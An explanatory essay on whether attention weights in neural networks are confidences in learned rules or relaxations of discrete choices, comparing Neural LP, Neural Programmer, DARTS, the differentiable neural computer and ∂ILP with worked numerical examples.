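# What attention weights mean: confidences in rules or approximations of discrete choices

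## The two readings and the terms they rest on

Attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that a neural network gives to a set of options, such as the words of a sentence, the operations of a program or a list of logical rules. They usually add up to 1. Where a conventional program would pick one option, the network computes the result of every option, multiplies each result by its weight and adds up the products. Researchers have read the trained weights in two ways. Some take them as a measure of how heavily the model relies on each option. Others take them as fractional approximations of the single choice the designers want, used in training because a network cannot easily learn that choice directly.

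Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017) describe the disagreement in the related-work section of *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*, which introduced Neural LP, a neural network that learns if-then rules from a collection of facts. They write that earlier networks that learn small programs also use attention to choose operations "softly", but that the weights in those networks are "simply approximations to binary choices". In Neural LP, they treat the weights as confidences in rules, which "have semantic meanings". They therefore do not replace softmax with hardmax when the trained model answers new questions.

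### Softmax, hardmax and one-hot weights

Softmax and hardmax are two ways of turning scores into weights. The network first computes a score for each option, which can be any real number, positive or negative. Softmax then gives option j the weight

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

where s₁ to sₙ are the scores and exp is the exponential function. Take three options with scores 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three options lead to the values 10, 20 and 40, the weighted sum is about 15.1, a value that no single option would have produced.

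Hardmax gives weight 1 to the highest-scoring option and 0 to the rest. For the same scores, the weights are 1, 0 and 0, and the output is 10. Weights with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere are called one-hot, and they express a single choice. For ties, *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines versions of hardmax that give all the weight to the leftmost or the rightmost tied option, and another that splits it equally among the tied options, in which case the weights are no longer one-hot.

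With two or more options, softmax can come close to a one-hot set but never reaches it, because an exponential is always above zero, so a weight slightly below 1 doesn't indicate doubt. The weights get closer to one-hot as the gaps between the scores grow, and designers can widen or narrow those gaps by dividing every score by a number called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the first weight in the example rises above 0.9999. At a temperature of 10, the weights flatten to 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30, but the ranking of the options stays the same. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023), a monograph on networks that contain hidden discrete choices, describes another function, sparsemax, which returns exact zeros when one score leads by enough. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, it gives exactly 1, 0 and 0.

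The word "hard" has another meaning in this literature. In *Attention* (2023), which treats attention as a problem of probability, hard attention means drawing one option at random, with the soft weights as probabilities. The first option in the example would then be drawn about two times in three, whereas hardmax, which involves no chance, would pick it every time.

### Why a hard choice is difficult to learn

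Designers who want a single choice still train with soft weights because gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, needs a slope to follow. It calculates how a tiny change in each adjustable number would affect the error, then moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose the correct output in the example is 20, the value of the second option. Under hardmax the output is 10. Raising the second score from 1 to 1.01 leaves the weights at 1, 0 and 0 and the output at 10, so the slope is zero. The output jumps when the second score overtakes the first, but the slope is zero on both sides of the jump.

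*Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* reduces the problem to choosing 1 if a single score is positive and 0 if it is negative. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the switching point, where the function is discontinuous. Softmax avoids this problem because its weights change smoothly with the scores. In the three-option example, the same increase from 1 to 1.01 raises the second weight from 0.245 to 0.247 and the output from 15.15 to 15.16. Training can move the output towards 20 through many such small steps.

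The soft version can also output 20 in a way the designer did not intend, by putting two thirds of the weight on the first option, one third on the third, and none on the second. With those weights, hardmax would choose the first option, and the output would fall back to 10. So a soft model can fit its training data very well without finding the right single choice.

Softening a choice also requires that whatever part of the system receives the result can use an average of the options. The monograph gives the example of a network that writes a program as text and passes it to a compiler. No compiler can process a text halfway between two programs, so soft weights over whole programs are useless there. The networks that Yang and colleagues had in mind avoid this problem by averaging the numerical results of operations.

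### Knowledge graphs and chain rules

Neural LP learns from a knowledge graph, a set of facts of the form relation(entity, entity). A small family might supply mother(Ada, Ben), meaning that Ada is the mother of Ben, and father(Ben, Cleo). A rule states a pattern over such facts, with variables in place of names:

grandparent(X, Z) ← mother(X, Y) ∧ father(Y, Z)

The arrow means "if" and the wedge means "and", so X is a grandparent of Z if X is the mother of some Y who is the father of Z. If X is Ada, Y is Ben and Z is Cleo, the rule yields the new fact grandparent(Ada, Cleo). This is a chain rule (unrelated to the one in calculus) because its conditions form a path through the graph from X to Y to Z. In Yang and colleagues' formulation, each chain rule has a confidence between 0 and 1. To answer a question, the model scores each candidate by adding the confidences of the rules that lead to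 it, then ranks the candidates by score.

A single chain rule is seldom enough to define a relation, even a family relation. Sharifi, Wei and Fallah (2026) tested *ANDRE*, a recent system for learning logical rules, on the grandparent relation, and it learned four rules: mother of a mother, father of a father, mother of a father and father of a mother. All four are correct, but each covers only one kind of grandparent.

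A model that builds a two-step chain, choosing "mother" or "father" at each step, can express four rules. One-hot weights at both steps select one rule, while soft weights of 0.6 for "mother" and 0.4 for "father" at each step keep all four. Neural LP multiplies the weights along the chain to get a rule's confidence, so mother of a mother would get 0.36, each mixed rule 0.24 and father of a father 0.16.

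### What each reading claims

On the **confidence reading**, the soft weights are the result of training. They measure how much the model relies on each of several rules, and the model uses them unchanged when it answers questions. A weight of 0.36 on a rule does not necessarily mean that the rule holds in 36% of cases.

On the **relaxation reading**, the soft weights only make a discrete choice trainable by gradient descent. In mathematics, "relaxation" means replacing a problem that allows only discrete answers with one that also allows everything in between. The discrete choice is the result, so once training ends, the designer no longer needs the fractions and rounds them to 1 and 0.

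The quickest way to tell which reading researchers have adopted is to look at what they do with the weights after training. Yang and colleagues keep and publish them. From a large collection of general facts, their model, Neural LP, learned three rules for where a person married. The rule with the highest confidence, 1.00, predicts a location inside the country of the person's nationality. The rule that predicts the country itself has a confidence of 0.35, and the rule that predicts a location inside a place where the person has lived has 0.24. The researchers divided each confidence by the largest one for the relation, so 1.00 marks the top rule, not certainty. They present the differences in confidence as part of what the model learned.

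*Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015), one of the earlier program-learning networks, instead uses soft selection of operations during training and hard selection at test time. The same practice is common in the automated design of neural networks. *DARTS* (2018) places a softmax over candidate operations, such as convolution or pooling, at each connection of a network, and at the end of the search keeps only the operation with the highest weight.

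The difference between the two readings is clearer when the weights are nearly even. Suppose training ends with 0.6 on one option and 0.4 on another. Under the confidence reading, this is a finding that the model uses both options, the first somewhat more. Under the relaxation reading, the weights have not converged to a single choice, and training is in that sense unfinished.

Chu, Zhou and colleagues make this argument in *Fair DARTS* (2019). They take the basic premise of DARTS to be that the softmax weights approximate a one-hot set, and they checked whether this held in the method's own results. In one layer of an image-recognition network, the two highest of seven weights were 0.269 and 0.235, which rounding turns into 1 and 0. On a connection in another search, the leading weights were 0.176 and 0.174, and Chu and colleagues saw no good reason to prefer one operation to the other.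 They consider this a defect of the method. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) makes the same criticism of a later variant of DARTS, whose top two weights it describes as "too close to identify a suitable candidate operation".

Researchers who want a discrete choice often add a term to the training loss that pushes the weights toward 0 or 1. Chu and colleagues give each operation an independent weight, so several can reach 1 together. Their term lowers the loss by the squared distance between a weight and 0.5, which is 0.01 for a weight of 0.6 and 0.25 for a weight of 0 or 1. Sharifi and colleagues penalize entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. Their system can include, negate or leave out each possible condition of a rule. Weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 on these three options add about 0.67 to the entropy term, while one-hot weights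 add practically nothing.

Such a penalty makes sense if the weights are meant to approximate a discrete choice. Under the confidence reading it would be a mistake, because it would erase the proportions that the weights are meant to record. In the two-step family model, it would tend to leave one correct rule and remove three.

The relaxation reading, like the other reading, is compatible with tasks that have several correct rules, provided that the designer leaves room for them. Sharifi and colleagues' system has several slots for rules, each with its own weights. On the grandparent task, the weights in each slot moved close to a clear choice, and the four slots together held the four rules.

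The vocabulary is also an unreliable guide to which reading applies. Sharifi and colleagues use thresholds to decide which conditions belong in a rule, though they call them "confidence thresholds" and write of "learned confidence". This amounts to rounding the weights, so their system fits the relaxation reading. They acknowledge that borderline weights can make the extracted rules sensitive to the choice of threshold.

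### Weights for a task and weights for one input

How much a reader can learn from a weight also depends on what the network computes it from. In Neural LP, the weights depend only on the relation in question. The network that produces them receives "grandparent" or "marriage location" as input, but never the person's name, so every question about grandparents uses the same weights, whether it concerns Ada or somebody absent from the training data. Because the weights are fixed for the whole task, they can support a general statement, and Yang and colleagues can write the result as a rule with variables.

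A transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, instead computes new attention weights for every text. Transformers in practical use do this with softmax, as *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) notes. At each position in the text, the network computes two vectors, a query and a key. The score between two positions is the dot product of the query at one and the key at the other (the sum of the products of their matching entries), divided by a constant. Softmax turns the scores for each position into weights over all the positions it may draw on. Training fixes the matrices that produce the queries and keys, but the weights depend on the text. A layer usually contains several attention heads, each of which does this calculation with its own matrices. A 20-word sentence with one word per position gives up to 400 weights in each head.

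Suppose that in "The cat slept because it was tired", the position of "it" puts a weight of 0.6 on "cat". That weight describes one step in the processing of one sentence. To show that the network generally links pronouns to the nouns they stand for, someone would have to collect weights over many sentences and find that the pattern holds.

Some systems fall in between. Yang and colleagues also ran Neural LP on plain English questions about films, where the input is the average of the vectors for the question's common words. Two wordings of the same question can therefore give the same rule different weights, and so different confidences. DARTS differs most from the transformer because its weights are the same for every image. This makes them as general as Neural LP's, but its designers still round them.

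## Neural LP: soft weights read as confidences in rules

To learn rules for a relation such as "grandparent", a system has to find which chains of relations lead to the right answers and decide how much confidence to put in each chain. Most earlier rule learners searched for rules in discrete steps, such as adding a condition, and fitted the confidences numerically between steps. In Neural LP, Yang and colleagues combined both tasks in a single calculation that can be trained end to end by gradient descent. Multiplying out the trained weights gives a list of rules with a number in front of each. The researchers attribute a "semantic" meaning to these numbers, reading them as confidences in the rules.

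### Rules as products of matrices

Neural LP takes its basic operations from *TensorLog* (Cohen, 2016), a system for reasoning over databases that turns logical rules into matrix multiplications. Each relation becomes a square matrix with one row and one column for every entity. In Neural LP's version, the entry in row i and column j is 1 if the knowledge graph contains relation(i, j), and 0 otherwise. Each entity becomes a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that entity's place.

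Take the facts mother(Ada, Ben) and father(Ben, Cleo), and the question of who Cleo's grandparents are. Multiplying the "father" matrix by Cleo's vector gives a vector with a 1 for Ben, the father of Cleo. Multiplying the "mother" matrix by that result gives a 1 for Ada. Together, the two multiplications apply the rule

grandparent(Y, X) ← mother(Y, Z) ∧ father(Z, X)

to the case where X is Cleo. The matrix on the right acts first, so the calculation starts from the last condition of the rule and works back to the first. A rule with three conditions is a product of three matrices, and so on.

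These products also count the people who could fill the place of Z. If there were three, the resulting vector would contain a 3 for Y instead of a 1.

Cohen's system learns weights for facts, but someone has to supply the rules. To give a rule a weight, the user adds a condition to it, a fact that appears nowhere else, and that fact's weight then applies to the whole rule. The system scores an answer by multiplying the weights of the facts in each explanation, then adding up the products.

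The sum can be higher than the probability that the answer is true. Suppose two facts each have a weight of 0.6, and either is enough to establish the answer. If the facts are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 0.84. Cohen's sum is 1.2, because it double-counts the case in which both hold. He accepts the error because the exact calculation takes a lot of computation, and then rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.

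*Neural Query Language* (2019) describes TensorLog's semantics as derived from "proof-counting" logics such as stochastic logic programs. In a stochastic logic program, every rule has a probability. A derivation's score is the product of the probabilities of the rules it uses, and an answer's score is the sum of the scores of all its derivations. In the normalized version, the probabilities of all rules with the same type of conclusion add up to 1. Yang and colleagues describe their own weighted rules as similar to these programs. Under this comparison, a rule's "confidence" is its share in the process that generates answers, which can be large even if the rule's conclusions are often false.

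### From one weight per rule to one weight per step

For each relation, Yang and colleagues want a sum over all possible rules, in which each term is the rule's confidence times the product of its matrices. Applying this sum to the given entity's vector gives a score for every candidate answer.

Learning a separate confidence for every rule is difficult because there are so many rules. FB15KSelected, one of the paper's test datasets, contains general facts from the Freebase database and has 237 relations. Adding the inverse of each relation, so that a chain can follow a fact in either direction, brings the total to 474. That allows 224,676 two-step rules for each relation the model has to predict. Gradient descent also cannot list rules, because that is a discrete task.

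Neural LP's solution is to exchange the sum and the product. At each step, the model forms a weighted sum of all the relation matrices, and it multiplies these sums together instead of adding up weighted products of matrices. Two steps over 474 relations need 948 weights.

With two relations, P and Q, the calculation is short enough to write out. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for P and 0.2 for Q at the first step, and 0.7 for P and 0.3 for Q at the second, and that the model uses both steps. Since the first step stands on the right, the product is

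(0.7 P + 0.3 Q)(0.8 P + 0.2 Q) = 0.56 PP + 0.24 QP + 0.14 PQ + 0.06 QQ.

Each term on the right is a rule with its confidence:

| First step | Second step | Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | P | query(Y, X) ← P(Y, Z) ∧ P(Z, X) | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
| P | Q | query(Y, X) ← Q(Y, Z) ∧ P(Z, X) | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| Q | P | query(Y, X) ← P(Y, Z) ∧ Q(Z, X) | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 |
| Q | Q | query(Y, X) ← Q(Y, Z) ∧ Q(Z, X) | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |

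The four confidences add up to 1, so the model's output is a weighted average of what the four rules would produce separately.

Every rule still has a definite coefficient after Yang and colleagues exchange the sum and product. As the table shows, multiplying out the brackets gives it exactly. One reviewer of their paper called the original sum over rules "quite intuitive and elegant" but wrote that after the exchange "any claim of interpretability becomes void", which goes too far.

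But the exchange restricts which confidences are possible. Four confidences that add up to 1 can vary in three independent ways, whereas the two pairs of weights can vary in only two. For example, no choice of weights gives 0.5 each to PP and QQ and nothing to the mixed rules. DRUM, a successor from 2019, criticised this limitation. The same reviewer pointed out that one could simply generate all rules of length two and fit a separate parameter to each.

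Yang and colleagues define a candidate's score as the sum of the confidences of the rules that lead to it, but their matrices add a rule's confidence once for every path. Suppose PP and QQ lead to the same candidate by one path each, so its score is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. A second candidate follows only from the rule with confidence 0.24, but through three middle entities. Its score would be 0.24 by the definition, but the matrices give it 0.72, which ranks it above the first candidate.

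### Rules of different lengths

So far all rules have the same number of conditions. To allow shorter ones, Yang and colleagues keep the result of every step in a memory, which starts with the vector of the given entity. At each step, the model takes a weighted average of all the earlier entries, multiplies it by the weighted sum of relation matrices, and stores the result. After the last step, it takes a weighted average of everything in the memory to get the final scores.

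The model has two sets of attention weights. The operator weights set how much each relation counts at a step, and the memory weights set how much each earlier result counts. In the example, the second step continued entirely from the first, and the final average took only the second step's result. Suppose instead that the final average gives a weight of 0.25 to the first step's result and 0.75 to the second's. P alone is then a rule with confidence 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and Q alone has confidence 0.05. The confidences of the two-step rules fall to 0.42, 0.18, 0.105 and 0.045, so all six still add up to 1.

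A recurrent neural network produces both sets of weights. It carries a summary of its earlier steps forward in its state, a list of 128 numbers. At each step it receives a vector for the relation being queried, except at the last step, when it receives an end marker. It computes the operator weights by applying softmax to a linear function of its current state, and the memory weights by applying softmax to the dot products of its current state with each earlier state. Yang and colleagues chose a recurrent network partly because they expected the right weights at one step to depend on those at previous steps.

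Another reviewer doubted that such a model learns rules, because the calculation seems to determine which part of a rule the network applies next. But the network never receives the intermediate results of the calculation on the graph, so the attention weights depend only on the relation.

Training uses pairs of entities for which the relation holds. Gradient descent adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of the correct answer's score. Because the weights at each step add up to 1, increasing the weight of one relation reduces the total weight of the others.

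### Recovering the rules

The recovery algorithm generalizes the multiplication in the example to any number of relations and steps. It starts with an empty rule of confidence 1. At each step, it multiplies the confidence of every partial rule from earlier steps by the memory weight for the step that rule came from. It then extends each partial rule by every relation in turn, multiplying the confidence by that relation's operator weight. After the last step, it multiplies the confidences by the final memory weights and returns the list of rules with their confidences.

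The list can contain the same rule twice. The model can apply P at the first step and include that result in the final average, or skip the first step and apply P at the second. The published algorithm stores these as two entries, so a reader has to add their weights to get the total for "P alone". With two relations and two steps, the full list has nine entries for seven distinct rules, including the empty rule, which returns the given entity.

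Yang and colleagues found that rescaling the memory vectors to length 1 during training sometimes helped, but the recovery algorithm leaves out this step. Where they used it, the relative weights of shorter and longer rules can differ between the model and the recovered list. Johnson, Kerce and Fekri (2025), in *GLIDR*, note that Neural LP and DRUM count paths and mix different chains, which can make it hard to extract rules that correctly reflect the soft model.

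### What dividing by the largest confidence hides

Yang and colleagues divide the confidences of their printed rules by the largest one. In the example with P and Q, this turns 0.56, 0.24, 0.14 and 0.06 into 1.00, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.11. The new values keep the ratios between the rules but no longer show each rule's share of the total.

Suppose the graph contained twenty more relations. At the first step, P has a weight of 0.4, Q has 0.1 and each of the others has 0.025. At the second step, P has 0.35, Q has 0.15 and each of the others has 0.025. The same four rules still rank highest, with confidences of 0.14, 0.06, 0.035 and 0.015, but they account for only a quarter of the total. The other 480 rules share the rest. After the division, the top four again appear as 1.00, 0.43, 0.25 and 0.11. Someone who reads only the printed list can't tell a model that relies on four rules from one that gets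 most of its weight from hundreds of minor ones.

In the paper's notation, the three rules for where a person married, which come from FB15KSelected, are:

- 1.00 marriage_location(C, A) ← nationality(C, B) ∧ contains(B, A)
- 0.35 marriage_location(B, A) ← nationality(B, A)
- 0.24 marriage_location(C, A) ← place_lived(C, B) ∧ contains(B, A)

The printed numbers are consistent with different confidences before division. If the model had no other rules for this relation, those confidences would be about 0.63, 0.22 and 0.15. If the three rules together held only a tenth of the weight, the confidences would be 0.063, 0.022 and 0.015.

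The numbers can't be compared across relations either. The paper also lists three rules for when one place partially contains another, with values of 1.00, 0.45 and 0.35. The value 0.35 appears in both lists, but it is a fraction of a different maximum in each.

### The 2017 experiments

Yang and colleagues first tested Neural LP on two small datasets long used for rule learning. UMLS (Unified Medical Language System) contains 5,960 facts that link 135 biomedical concepts through 46 relations, such as "treats" and "diagnoses". Kinship contains 9,587 facts about 104 Alyawarra people in Central Australia. According to Johnson and colleagues, each participant looked at photographs of the other 103 and gave the kinship term for each.

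The researchers split the data at random in a ratio of 6:2:1. They used the largest part to build the matrices, the second for training questions and the third for test questions. They compared Neural LP with Iterative Structural Gradient, which alternates between adjusting the confidences of its rules and adding new rules based on the slope of the error. They measured Hits@10, the percentage of test questions for which the correct entity ranks in the top ten.

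| | Iterative Structural Gradient, up to 2 steps | Iterative Structural Gradient, up to 3 steps | Neural LP, up to 2 steps | Neural LP, up to 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | 43.5 | 43.3 | 92.0 | 93.2 |
| Kinship | 59.2 | 59.0 | 90.2 | 90.1 |

Yang and colleagues attribute these large differences mainly to training everything together, though they call this a conjecture and ran no experiment to isolate the cause. Allowing a third step made little difference on either collection.

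Hits@10 is a lenient measure when there are so few entities. On Kinship, a random ranking would put the right person in the top ten about one time in ten. *Rule Induction in Knowledge Graphs Using Linear Programming* (2021) reports Neural LP results on a different split of the data, with ties broken at random. Its Hits@10 figures are slightly higher (95.8% for UMLS and 92.5% for Kinship), but the model ranked the correct answer first in only 60.1% of cases on UMLS and 52.0% on Kinship.

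Another experiment tested whether the rules carry over to entities that the model has not seen in training. Yang and colleagues selected test questions at random and removed from the training questions every pair that shared an entity with them. They compared Neural LP with TransE, which learns a vector for each entity and predicts facts from these vectors. Besides FB15KSelected, they used WN18, a collection of facts about English words, and FB15K, the larger Freebase collection from which FB15KSelected comes. The Hits@10 results, with Neural LP's ordinary results for comparison, were:

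| | WN18 | FB15K | FB15KSelected |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, unseen entities | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Neural LP, unseen entities | 94.49 | 73.28 | 27.97 |
| Neural LP, ordinary test | 94.5 | 83.7 | 36.2 |

TransE was almost certain to lose accuracy, since it had no chance to learn useful vectors for the new entities. Neural LP also lost some accuracy on the two Freebase collections. Still, the experiment supports the claim that Neural LP's rules are general, because they contain variables and no entity names.

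However, this doesn't help decide between the two readings of the weights, because rules with weights rounded to 1 or 0 would also contain no entity names and would apply to unseen entities just as well.

### The evidence for the semantic claim

The paper's evidence for the claim that the weights have "semantic meanings" is the algebra and the printed rules. The algebra shows that every rule has a coefficient in the model's output, at least without the rescaling. The same can't be said of many neural networks. The printed examples show that some of the rules with high coefficients make sense. For example, people often do marry in the country of their nationality.

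Neither shows that the proportions matter. One could test this by replacing softmax with hardmax in the trained model and counting how many correct answers it loses, but Yang and colleagues report no such experiment. If the hardmax model did just as well, the fractions would be of little use for prediction. A much worse result would be evidence that the model needs several rules at once.

Yang and colleagues also do not check whether a rule with twice the confidence is right more often, or whether a second training run produces similar confidences. They measure only how well the model ranks answers, and a model can rank answers well with confidences that are wrong in other respects.

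The difference between confidences and approximations of discrete choices may matter little for one of Neural LP's tasks, answering plain English questions about films. Neural LP answered 94.6% of these correctly, and most of the rules it learned consisted of a single relation, such as "directed by". If nearly all the weight goes to one relation, the soft weights and their rounded version give almost the same answer.

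### The family by 2025 and 2026

Neural LP is now mainly a point of comparison. *QORH* (2026), a paper on predicting missing facts, still cites it and DRUM. *Generating Graph-Like Logical Rules for Knowledge Graph Reasoning via Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a Hits@10 for Neural LP of 77.47 on UMLS and 59.34 on Kinship, against 96.48 and 92.46 for its own system. It divides the data differently, so these figures are not comparable with those from 2017.

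Several newer systems avoid blending rules during the calculation. Cheng and colleagues' model generates complete rules, which may branch or contain loops, and receives a reward for good ones. Part of the reward is the rule's confidence in the older sense, which Ławrynowicz, Galárraga and colleagues (2024) define in *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* as a share counted in the data. Symbolic search is also still used. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) gives AnyBURL, which learns explicit rules from the graph, as its example of rule learning.

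GLIDR, by Johnson and colleagues, is closer to Neural LP. It places a softmax over relations at each position in a rule, and its rules can also branch and form loops. Johnson and colleagues call the weights "confidence values", but they describe the soft model as an approximation and expect training to collapse each mixture towards one relation. When a mixture does not collapse, their extraction method can keep several relations and join them with "or". For "niece", it produced a rule with the condition "aunt or uncle", but another condition in the same rule required that person to be somebody's brother, so the rule failed for aunts.

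## Soft weights as approximations of one hard choice

Many systems that learn programs by gradient descent are designed for each mixture to collapse towards one option, as Johnson and colleagues expect of GLIDR. Yang and colleagues wrote that the attention in earlier program-learning networks only approximates binary choices. They cited two papers on Neural Programmer, one that introduced a network that assembles itself from smaller modules, and one that introduced the differentiable neural computer, a network with an external memory. Their description fits Neural Programmer well, but not the other two systems.

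### Neural Programmer

Neural Programmer answers questions about a table by running a short program of built-in operations. At each step, it computes one softmax over the operations and another over the table's columns. A third softmax, over the numbers in the question, selects which one a comparison should use. One test question asks for the sum of column H over the rows where column C is greater than 50.32 and column E is less than 20.21. The trained model's program has four steps: "greater" on column C, "lesser" on column E, "and", and "sum" on column H.

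During training, the model blends the options at every step. If it puts a weight of 0.7 on 50.32 and 0.3 on 20.21 for the "greater" comparison, it compares column C with 41.29, a number that isn't in the question. If "sum" has a weight of 0.9 at the last step and the rest goes to operations that don't return a number, the answer is 10% too low. Neelakantan and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it matches to the first decimal place, so even weights close to one-hot could give wrong answers. At test time, they replace all three softmax layers with hardmax.

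With these hard choices, the model correctly answered every question about single-column tables and roughly 99% of questions about tables with three, five or ten columns. The numbers in the test tables came from a range twice as wide as the training range. Neelakantan and colleagues credit hardmax with keeping the answers independent of the numbers' scale. On a simpler task, ordinary recurrent networks reached nearly 80% accuracy, but fell to 30% when the range of numbers grew fivefold. Those networks also lacked the built-in operations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardmax.

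Neelakantan, Le and colleagues (2016), in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer*, moved from artificial questions to WikiTableQuestions, a collection of real questions and tables. The model had 15 operations and four steps, and it learned only from the final answers. A single model got 34.2% of test questions right, against 37.1% for the best earlier system, which used hand-designed methods to narrow the search for programs. The researchers also tried making the choices hard from the start. That version sampled operations and columns and used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method, to train on the samples that led to right answers, but it failed to learn. The model therefore needed soft weights for training, although the finished system makes hard choices.

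One-hot weights identify the program that the model ran, but they don't establish that the program correctly translates the question, because training evaluates only the answer. For the question "who was the next appointed director after lee p. brown?", the model selected the rows that match the name, moved to the next row, took the last row of the result and printed the name there. Neelakantan and colleagues point out that this program is reliable only if a single entry matches.

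The fractions are also useful at test time, when several models are combined. Averaging the softmax weights of 15 trained models at every step raised accuracy to 37.7%. Suppose one of three models gives "count" a weight of 0.9 and "print" 0.1, while the other two give "count" 0.45 and "print" 0.55. "Print" has the higher weight in two of the three models, but "count" has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.4. The weights show how strongly each model favours one answer to the same question. This makes them more than a by-product of training, but they still concern a single choice, so Yang and colleagues' description is fair.

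### Module networks and the differentiable neural computer

The second system is the dynamic neural module network, from *Learning to Compose Neural Networks for Question Answering* by Andreas and colleagues (2016). Its modules are small neural networks for tasks such as finding an object or following a relation, and a layout determines how they connect for each question. According to Neelakantan and colleagues, a grammatical parser supplies a few candidate layouts, and a neural network trained with REINFORCE searches among them.

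The choice of layout is therefore hard during training as well. The system samples one complete layout and runs it, and the probabilities only determine how often it tries each one. Some modules also use soft attention inside the layout, for example over the regions of an image, but these weights help calculate the answer and do not choose the program. "Approximations to binary choices" describes neither set of weights well. Neelakantan and colleagues also object that the method can't recover from parser errors, and that it is difficult to apply to tasks that need exact arithmetic because every module is a neural network.

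Graves and colleagues introduced the differentiable neural computer in *Hybrid Computing Using a Neural Network with Dynamic External Memory* (2016). It chooses where to read and write in a memory with many rows. To look something up, the network produces a key, a list of numbers that it compares with every row. The weight of row i is

aᵢ = exp(β · similarity(key, row i)) / (the sum of the same expression over all rows),

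and the result of reading is the weighted average of the rows. The network also sets β, which is always at least 1. A higher β concentrates the weights on the best match.

Yang and colleagues' description is only half right here. The soft weights approximate a hard choice in the sense that a conventional computer would read one address at a time. But the trained network still reads weighted averages, and no rounding step turns them into single addresses. The weights are also not confidences in rules, since the system has no list of rules.

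*Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) places the differentiable neural computer among systems that learn an implicit procedure, spread over a network's internal numbers, rather than an explicit program. It puts Neural Programmer in the same group, which is less convincing because Neural Programmer's hard choices at test time form a program that a person can read.

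### ∂ILP: belief in one definition

Evans and Grefenstette's own system, ∂ILP (differentiable inductive logic programming), is a better example of the relaxation reading than two of the three systems Yang and colleagues had in mind. Inductive logic programming looks for a set of rules, or clauses, that derives all the positive examples of a relation and none of the negative ones. One established method generates many candidate clauses and gives each a Boolean flag, which is on or off. A solver then searches for a setting of the flags that fits the examples.

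∂ILP replaces the flags with a softmax. Each relation to be defined gets exactly two clauses, one from each of two candidate lists. The system scores every possible pair and applies a single softmax to all the scores. If each list contains 100 clauses, there are 10,000 weights. Weighting the two lists separately would require only 200 weights, but Evans and Grefenstette found that version much less effective.

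They describe a pair's score as how strongly the system "believes" that the pair is the right way to define the relation. After softmax, they call it the probability that the pair is right. Each pair is a complete definition and competes with the others, so this is a belief about which single definition is correct. The two clauses within a pair don't compete, because the system applies both and, for each possible fact, keeps the higher of the two values they give it.

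The task of learning even numbers shows the difference. ∂ILP found this program, in which "pred" is a relation it invented:

- even(X) ← zero(X)
- even(X) ← even(Y) ∧ pred(Y, X)
- pred(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z) ∧ succ(Z, Y)

Here succ(X, Z) means that Z is the number after X, so pred(X, Y) means that Y is X plus two. The first clause covers only zero and the second covers the other even numbers, so both are necessary. A weight of 1 on the pair applies both in full. If the two clauses instead shared a total weight of 1, at least one would have a weight below 1, even though neither is doubtful.

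The grandparent relation can work the same way. In the earlier example, Neural LP divided the total weight among four correct rules and gave the father-of-a-father rule only 0.16. ∂ILP can invent one relation on this task. If that relation comes to mean "mother or father", a single definition, parent of a parent, covers all four kinds of grandparent, and every choice can be one-hot. A reader who interpreted Neural LP's 0.16 as the kind of belief that ∂ILP's weights represent would conclude that the father of a father is probably not a grandparent.

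During training, the system applies all the pairs to the known facts and averages their conclusions by weight. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps with the same weights, so its final output is not simply the probability that one program is right. The error measure compares this output with labels of 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones.

When the labels are correct, this pushes the weights towards a single choice without an additional penalty. Suppose the correct pair has a weight of 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 is on a pair that derives nothing. After one step, a positive example has a value of 0.6 and an error of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The error falls to about 0.11 at a weight of 0.9 and approaches zero as the weight approaches 1.

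Evans and Grefenstette use entropy to measure how concentrated the weights are. Entropy is zero when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. They report that, on tasks with correct labels, ∂ILP finds solutions with zero entropy unless training gets stuck in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error although a better solution exists elsewhere. Softmax weights can't have exactly zero entropy, so the reported value must be zero to the precision of the measurement.

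### When the weights do not concentrate

Evans and Grefenstette extract a program by keeping every clause with a probability above 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary. Up to nine alternatives can pass this threshold, whereas hardmax selects only one. Suppose one pair has a weight of 0.8 and another 0.2. In the soft model, a fact that only the second pair derives has a value of 0.2 after one step. If the extraction keeps both pairs, that fact is true in the resulting program. If the weight is instead spread evenly over 20 pairs, each has 0.05 and none passes the threshold.

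Whether training succeeds often depends on the random starting weights. The researchers ran ∂ILP 200 times on each of 20 tasks, with different starting weights each time, and counted the runs that had almost no error on new data. On 11 tasks, all 200 runs succeeded. The success rate was 96.5% on the grandparent task, 48.5% on a version of the even-number task, and 10% on "Fizz", which requires a definition of the multiples of three.

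Evans and Grefenstette deal with this by running the system many times, for example 100, and keeping the run with the lowest error on the training data. If each run has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all 100 fail is less than 1 in 30,000. They argue that choosing a run by its training error is safe because ∂ILP can express only general rules and cannot memorize individual examples.

Successful runs can also lead to different programs. On a task of judging whether one handwritten digit is smaller than another, one solution defined "less than" directly. Another counted up from the left-hand digit and checked whether it reached the right-hand one. A weight near 1 shows only which definition a run ended up with, and is not evidence against the others. If two pairs derive the same facts, the examples give no reason to prefer either, so a well-founded belief would be divided between them.

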